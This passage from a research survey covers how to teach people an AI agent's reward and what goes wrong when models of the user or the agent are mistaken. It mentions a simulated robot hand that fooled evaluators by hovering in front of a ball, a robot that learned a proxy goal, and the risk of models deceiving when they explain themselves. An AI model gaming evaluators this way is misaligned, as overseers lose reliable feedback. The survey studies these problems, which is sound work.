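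| Hypothesis | Old belief | New belief, intended reading | New belief, weaker reading | Teacher's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: fire first (true) | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| H2: patient first | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| H3: nearest task first | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

If P reads the sentence as intended, they learn as much from it as from state C, the most informative of the three scenes considered earlier. If they take the weaker reading, the sentence, though true, makes them more confident in their main mistake. By contrast, an example that P misses leaves their belief unchanged.

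Following the sentence with an example fixes most of the problem. If P then sees state C, where the robot passes a nearby patient to reach a distant fire, P's belief in H1 rises to 0.95 if P read the sentence as intended and to 0.77 if P took the weaker reading. The teacher could also check for the misreading with a quiz question about state A, where P would give the patient a probability of 0.68 after misreading the sentence and 0.19 otherwise.

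P may also doubt the source. If P thinks the teacher would say this with probability 0.6 when it's true and 0.4 when it's false, P's belief in H1 rises only from 0.2 to 0.27. Even if P believes H1, "fire first" doesn't specify what the robot does next or which way it drives round an obstacle. The same gap may help explain why stating the goal didn't fix people's predictions in the PPS study.

### Stating only the missing part

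A teacher can reduce the workload by stating only the part of the reward that the person is missing. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) introduces a system for this called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE). A robot and a person work on the same task for the same reward, which the robot knows completely. The robot is therefore both agent and teacher, and it infers what the person believes from their moves instead of from quiz answers. RARE assumes that a bad move comes from a mistaken idea of the reward, never from poor planning.

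1. **Candidates.** The designers divide the reward into *n* parts, each of which the person either knows or doesn't. That gives 2ⁿ possible states of knowledge, and the program computes the best policy for each.
2. **Inference.** As the person acts, the program scores each candidate by how probable the person's moves are under its policy.
3. **Decision.** The robot chooses between carrying on with the task and interrupting. It plans this choice in an MDP in which the person's knowledge is hidden, and it speaks when it expects the correction to be worth the interruption.
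4. **Choice of content.** The program simulates the rest of the task with the person's estimated policy. It then adds one missing part at a time, simulates again, and picks the part that raises the true reward most.
5. **Statement.** It fills in a template saying that the planned action will lead to failure, and which part of the reward is the reason.

In a small example by Tabrez and colleagues, one corner of a grid is worth 10 and another is worth 100. Someone who heads for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100, so the robot should mention it.

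The scoring formula in the second step looks too weak for long sequences. RARE gives candidate *i* a score proportional to exp(*pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the probability of the observed moves under that candidate. No candidate can score more than 2.72 times as high as another, because *pᵢ* lies between 0 and 1. If ten moves each have probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under another, Bayes' rule favours the first by about 3.5 billion to 1, but RARE favours it by only 1.4 to 1. Further moves narrow the gap, since any long sequence has a probability close to 0 under every candidate.

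### Did the explanations repair anything?

Tabrez and colleagues tested RARE with 26 people from a university, all with science or engineering backgrounds. Each played a version of Sudoku with a robot arm on a six-by-six board, using coloured blocks instead of numbers. No colour could repeat within a row or touch itself, even diagonally. The person and the robot each filled the three rows nearest to them, so their choices could conflict where their rows met. Before placing a block, participants put it in a staging area and did a multiplication problem, which gave the robot time to interrupt.

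When a move would have made the board unsolvable, the robot warned ten participants without giving a reason. It told another ten which rule the move would eventually break. The remaining six never made such a mistake, so they heard no warning.

| | Warning only | Warning with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in failure | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The researchers hadn't predicted this difference, but it is large for so few people (*p* is about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which they don't report). Participants who heard a reason also rated the robot as more helpful than those who got only a warning (*p* < 0.009). They didn't rate it as significantly more intelligent (*p* = 0.225), and ratings of its sociability didn't differ significantly.

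Comments from the warning-only group suggest that they went ahead because they couldn't see what was wrong with the move and didn't trust the robot. One complained that "it did not give details regarding the wrong step". In the belief model, they correspond to a doubtful listener, whose belief hardly changes. Of the two people who failed despite hearing a reason, one was too absorbed in the game to listen and the other had begun to treat the robot as an opponent.

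This is good evidence for giving reasons with a warning, but weaker evidence that RARE corrects beliefs about a reward. The researchers taught everyone the rules and checked their understanding with practice puzzles before the game, so participants who made fatal moves had probably failed to see several moves ahead. RARE assumes people don't make that kind of error. The researchers also did not test what participants believed about the reward afterwards.

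RARE also covers only some of the mistakes a user can make. Tabrez and colleagues say that it looks for missing parts of the reward, not imaginary ones. User Q, who thinks the rescue robot cares about distance, has added a part that isn't there. User P knows about both the fire and the patient but has them in the wrong order. The number of possible states of knowledge is also a problem, because ten parts give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million.

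### Explaining in conversation

A language model could answer follow-up questions, which RARE's templates can't, and it might detect from a user's reply that they had misunderstood a sentence. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* describes an explainer of this kind. It would track what the user knows, offer explanations unprompted, and continue over several turns. In one imagined case, a chess program with a language model finds out which ideas a player already understands and sets puzzles slightly beyond them.

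The paper makes these proposals without reporting any experiments, and it explains why good experiments would be hard. The user's replies are part of the method, so no two conversations are alike, and researchers would struggle to repeat a result or isolate its cause. To measure success, the paper suggests asking users to predict the model's responses to new inputs, much like the prediction tests used for robots. It also recommends using language models as stand-ins for users during development. Lage and colleagues' simulated learners did not predict well how real people would score, so results from these stand-ins need checking against people.

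A harder problem is that a language model explaining its own behaviour has no complete specification of its reward, which is what RARE uses to find the missing part. The proposal acknowledges that models often lack accurate information about why they behave as they do. It relies on the model being cooperative, and recommends inspecting the model's internals where deception would be dangerous. If the language model were explaining a separate agent with a known reward, a teacher could at least check each statement against the true reward weights.

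Merker and colleagues tested a much narrower use of a language model. In simulation, they gave GPT-5.2 a description of the mug task and a list of eight features, four of them irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple. The model picked those it judged a typical person would consider necessary, and the robot asked for demonstrations about those alone. The robot learned the reward at least as well as when it asked about features at random, and often faster. A teacher could use such judgements to decide which features to mention first. However, they are guesses about people in general, and the people in this test were simulated.

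## What happens when the model of the user or of the agent is wrong?

The teachers described so far need a list of beliefs that includes the user's own, a rule for how the user learns, a user who knows how the world works, and a correct account of the agent's objective. If any of these conditions fails, the calculations still produce results with high stated confidence, so the error is easy to overlook.

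### A belief that isn't on the list

Suppose R, a third user of the invented rescue robot, thinks that the robot clears debris first, then goes to the fire, then to the patient. The teacher's list contains only "fire first" (H1, true), "patient first" (H2) and "nearest task first" (H3), with equal probabilities. The teacher asks R about states B and D. In both, the debris is nearest and the fire is farther away, and B also has a distant patient. R predicts "debris" both times, which matches H3. The next table uses the same likelihoods as the earlier examples.

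| | H1 | H2 | H3 | What R believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Debris first |
| R answers "debris" in state B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Debris first |
| R answers "debris" in state D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | Debris first |
| R sees four scenes like state C | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | Debris first |

After two answers, the teacher is almost certain that R believes H3. It tries to correct that belief by showing scenes like state C, in which the robot passes a nearby patient to reach a distant fire. After four such scenes, it estimates R's belief in the truth at 0.98 and stops. But these scenes contain no debris, so R expected the robot to go to the fire every time and has learned nothing.

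Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem because it compares the hypotheses only with one another, however badly they all fit. The entropy rule for choosing questions makes things worse. A scene with the fire nearest and the debris farther away would reveal R's belief, because R would still answer "debris". But all three listed hypotheses predict "fire" there, so the rule gives the question no value.

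One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that gives every action the same probability. If all four hypotheses start with equal probability, the catch-all has a probability of 0.17 after R's first two answers. Two more answers of "debris", in scenes where the fire is nearest, would raise it to 0.84. The teacher still couldn't tell what R believes, but it could tell that its list of hypotheses was inadequate and invite R to explain or ask questions. Lee's particle filter resets in response to a similar warning, but it can only add new weights for features the designers listed.

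Huang and colleagues' longer version of the driving study, published in 2019, examines several ways a model of the learner can be wrong, and Huang's thesis gives the details. In one test, simulated users ignored either the car's acceleration or its turning. They could learn at most the correct trade-off among the other four features, and teaching became much less effective. Exact learners did worst because the car's path was often not optimal under the closest belief they could hold, so a truthful example made them reject that belief.

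When the simulated users ignored acceleration, the examples that taught them best had also worked best with real people. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too, since it is hard to notice in a video.

Users who considered a feature that the car ignored learned as well as users who considered only the features it used. However, Huang counted any belief with the right trade-offs among the car's own features as a success. A user who wrongly believed that the car strongly avoids turning could therefore have counted as a success, even though they would be wrong about many lane changes.

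### Examples chosen for the wrong kind of learner

A teacher may have the right list but the wrong idea of how the user learns from an example. To see how much this matters, Huang and colleagues simulated one learner that used exact inference and one for each of their inexact models. They taught each learner with the examples chosen for every other learner, and also with a random set.

By design, each learner did at least as well with the examples chosen for it as with any others. The random set taught the inexact learners very little. Examples chosen with the Euclidean distance, which compares how paths look, were the most robust across learners. One such set also did best with people. This is only one case, but it suggests that a designer who doesn't know how users learn should look for examples that work fairly well under several models.

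The thesis also varies how readily learners give up a hypothesis, by changing the threshold τ or the rate λ by a factor of two. Learners who were more cautious than the teacher assumed ended up with almost no belief in the truth, whichever examples they saw. Less cautious learners did well with every set chosen using the reward or Euclidean distance. So it seems safer to assume that users learn slowly, even if this means showing them some unnecessary examples. The size of the effect is worrying because τ and λ were picked from a list in which each value was ten times the previous one, which is too coarse to rule out an error of a factor of two.

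Simulations like these cover only the errors that researchers think to simulate, as do the ones in which AI Teacher's planner still worked with a wrong model of the user. Real users may differ from the model in other ways.

Huang's proposed improvement is a model with two parts. One infers a reward, and the other compares a new traffic scene with similar scenes the user has watched. The model takes the lower of the two predictions, so it predicts that a user will expect a path only if both parts support it. Huang compared the models' predictions with participants' confidence ratings from the earlier studies.

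| Model of the user | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Inferring a reward (five versions) | 0.34 to 0.40 |
| Comparing with similar scenes | 0.40 |
| Both combined | 0.40 to 0.61 |

The combined model explains why people who had seen the car merge ahead didn't expect it to merge behind. But Huang designed it after seeing that pattern, so it needs a test on new participants. The comparison also shows only how well the model describes people's answers, not how well it would choose examples.

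### Reading too much into an example

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study a similar mismatch with the roles reversed, where a person demonstrates and a robot infers the reward. A *literal* person just does the task well, while a *pedagogic* person acts to inform the robot. The robot can take the behaviour at face value or assume that the person is teaching.

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, and a pedagogic robot lowers it to 0. If the person was just walking and grass is in fact allowed, both robots' estimates have moved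 the wrong way, but only the pedagogic robot is now certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan proved that this imbalance holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, with ties possible, the pairs are:

1. a pedagogic person and a pedagogic robot
2. a pedagogic person and a literal robot
3. a literal person and a literal robot
4. a literal person and a pedagogic robot

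A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so that pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a literal robot. A pedagogic person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on demonstrations by 60 people from one of the experiments in *Showing versus Doing*. Some had only done the task, and others knew that a learner would watch. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did much worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. Unexpectedly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The pedagogic model fit only 70%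 of those people better than the literal model did. When they simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop explains only part of the result, so people must differ from the model in other ways too.

The same reasoning applies when a program teaches a person. The worst case would be a program that shows random clips to a user who assumes someone chose them for a reason. It would therefore help to tell users how the program selects the clips.

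A more accurate model of people doesn't always solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and yet be worse at working out what lies behind it. Their numerical example carries over to a quiz with three possible answers:

| Belief | Users | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a teacher knew these frequencies exactly but started by assuming that X and Y were equally common. It would treat answer 2 as no evidence either way, because a third of each group gives it. A second teacher starts from the same assumption but wrongly thinks that two thirds of Y users give answer 2. It predicts the answers less well, but it leans towards Y after answer 2, and two of the three people who gave that answer believe Y. This error happens to offset the wrong starting assumption. Designers who fit a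 likelihood to quiz data should therefore check how well it identifies the beliefs of users whose beliefs are already known, as well as how well it predicts answers.

### Wrong beliefs about how the world works

A user who understands an agent's priorities can still predict its behaviour badly if they are wrong about what its actions lead to. Wrong beliefs about the agent's situation can also keep a user from learning its priorities. Suppose user P sees the rescue robot drive past a nearby patient to a distant fire, but wrongly thinks that something is blocking the way to the patient. The robot's choice then fits "patient first" as well as it fits "fire first". Under the teacher's model, P's belief in "fire first", the true priority, rises from 0.2 to 0.69, but P's actual belief stays at 0.2.

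In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested whether beliefs of this kind change the feedback people give to an agent. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for an elf who wanted a cookie and had to avoid holes. The maps showed either grass or ice. The researchers then told each participant, at random, either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so participants couldn't check what they had been told.

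Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. The researchers scored each response by how close the resulting route was to the best route for stable ground and to the best route for slippery ground.

The instructions changed the danger ratings by about 1.3 standard deviations on the grass maps and 0.9 on the ice maps. People who rated the edge as more dangerous gave feedback that favoured safer routes, and the effect didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. A program that assumed everyone understood the ground correctly could mistake some participants' belief that the edge was dangerous for a preference for longer routes.

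The experiment is good evidence that the instructions changed the feedback, but weaker evidence about why. The researchers split the effect into a part that passed through the danger rating and a part that didn't.

| Maps | Through the rating | Not through the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.33 | 0.66 |

The figures are in standard deviations of the feedback score. On the ice maps, the rating did not account for about two thirds of the effect. A single five-point rating may be too crude to capture what people believed, or some participants may just have followed the tone of instructions that began with "Relax" or "BE CAREFUL!".

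The simplest remedy is for the teacher to ask the user separately about the world, such as whether the robot could reach the patient from where it is. A few lines of text had a large effect on beliefs in this experiment, so a short explanation might correct many such mistakes before the lesson starts. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching the agent would always be enough, because a cautious user may stop it from ever trying the action that would prove them wrong. They also describe a method by Gong and Zhang that estimates a person's preferences and beliefs about the world together. Gong and Zhang found that ignoring those beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

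### When the teacher doesn't know the agent's objective

Every teacher in the user studies had the correct reward or policy to teach from. Huang says her method doesn't apply directly to policies a robot learned by imitation or reinforcement learning, because it assumes an optimal agent. Such a policy may not be optimal for any objective the designers could write down.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a program fits a *reward model* to their choices, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. What people wanted, what the reward model learned and what the agent ends up doing can all differ.

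A teacher can still show what the agent does in tests. AI Teacher and PPS need only a policy, so they could teach one that nobody can explain, as long as the lessons cover only situations where someone has checked the agent's behaviour. Huang's own alternative is to show users an agent's *critical states*, where it strongly prefers one action to the others. Users can then judge whether to rely on the policy and when to take over.

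A teacher can also describe the reward model's tendencies. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this for reward models that score written answers. The language model receives two answers to the same question and lists specific features that might explain why one scored higher, such as ending with a summary (an invented example). The researchers test each explanation by editing the answers. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become training examples of what to say, and the others become examples of what to avoid.

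| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer before this feedback | Explainer after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 35% | 27% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38% | 38% | 43% |

The percentages are for the smallest of the three explainers that He and colleagues trained, and give the share of its explanations that passed both tests. The feedback clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed at least one test. Some failures may come from the editing, because it is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others. Even a correct explanation describes only what the reward model scores highly, and the agent may have learned something else.

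A teacher cannot correct a user's belief about the agent's objective if the teacher's own information is wrong. Suppose the rescue robot has learned to drive towards the brightest thing on the map. In every test, that was the fire, so its designers concluded that it prioritises fires. A teacher could raise the user's belief in "fire first" to 0.98, and the user would get full marks on quizzes drawn from the same tests. But the robot would drive towards a floodlight if it were brighter than the fire. The 0.98 would measure only how well the user agreed with the designers, and personalised teaching would have made the user more confident in the mistake.

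### When users' beliefs affect the training

People who give feedback for RLHF also have beliefs about the agent, which can influence what it learns. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. A car trained on that preference may take the cliff road, and if it drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

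They also prove a limit on the damage in a simplified setting, where people compare single steps without random errors and the agent follows all their preferences. Let δ be the largest gap between a person's estimate of an action's value for this agent and the estimate they would make under the ideal belief for training it. The agent's expected reward then falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, misjudging one action by 1 point could lower the expected reward by up to 10 points.

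In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues had an agent cross a small grid with a goal and cliffs. The agent sometimes acted at random, and a simulated person gave preferences based on how often they assumed this happened. The table gives the agent's average reward after training.

| Assumed share of random actions | True share 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
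| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns, although in the 30% column its advantage over assuming that the agent made no mistakes was small. In the 10% column, assuming no mistakes was better.

The researchers also tested whether beliefs about an agent change real people's preferences. They showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more careful one. People who had seen the crash favoured careful driving more than those who had seen the good drive (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis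 used 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

This creates a feedback loop in which people watch the agent, form a belief about it, and give feedback that changes it, which may make their belief out of date. A teaching system would join that loop if its users also gave feedback. Suppose a teacher corrects a nervous passenger's belief by showing clips of the car handling tight merges well. If that passenger later rates the car's driving, the clips may have the same effect as the good-driving video and push the car towards riskier merges. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training.

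Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting people's feedback in light of their beliefs instead of trying to correct those beliefs. They cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. From the camera's angle, evaluators sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval trained the robot to hold its hand there. A program with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

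Lang and Forré's model calculates an evaluator's score for a clip by multiplying how strongly the evaluator believes each feature was present by how much they value that feature, then adding the results. If the program knows the beliefs, it can solve for the values. Suppose an evaluator thinks the hand both grasped and lifted the ball and gives the clip 10 points. The program learns only that the two values add up to 10. If the evaluator gives 4 points to another clip in which they think the hand only grasped the ball, grasping must be worth 4 and lifting 6. Lang and Forré prove that the values are fully determined when the evaluator's beliefs across all the clips cover every combination of features that can occur.

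Their work is theoretical, and they accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They show that a broader model can be enough if it can represent the person's true beliefs and values, and they suggest building one from the internal features of large AI models. A model that leaves out what the person believes will attribute their feedback to the wrong thing, which is the same difficulty that user R posed for the rescue teacher.

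### From teaching to checking

A teaching system treats every disagreement between the user and the agent as the user's mistake. That makes sense when the agent's objective is correct by definition, but an agent that learned its reward may itself be wrong. *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes REVEALE, a system in which the agent explains its learned reward and the person who trained it looks for errors.

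Their example is a car that learned from a driver who always stopped for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The demonstrations never included a dog on its own, so at least four rewards fit them:

| What the car learned to stop for | Dog on its own | Plastic bag |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, ignoring dogs | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians with dogs | Drives on | Drives on |
| Pedestrians or dogs (intended) | Stops | Drives on |
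| Any object | Stops | Stops |

REVEALE narrows down the candidates as follows:

1. The agent picks the reward that best fits the demonstrations and any earlier feedback.
2. The person names a situation and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent gives the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.
3. The person approves or rejects the explanation. A low weight on dogs, for example, would show that the car may not stop for a dog on its own.
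4. After a rejection, the agent shows explanations from other candidate rewards, and the person picks the one closest to what they meant.
5. The agent updates its probabilities for the candidates and repeats the process until the person has approved every explanation.

This is like the earlier quizzes, except that the agent answers the questions and the person marks the answers. Mahmud and colleagues report that the method learned rewards that matched people's intentions in five test domains. They also found that adding more demonstrations, or more comparisons between them, didn't guarantee a better reward.

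The checks depend on which situations the person thinks of. Each explanation covers a single state, so someone who asks about dogs but never about plastic bags could approve a car that brakes for litter. The person must also know what they want and understand what the agent's actions lead to. Someone who wrongly believes that braking for a dog would make the car skid might reject the correct reward, and REVEALE would then change the agent to fit that mistaken belief.
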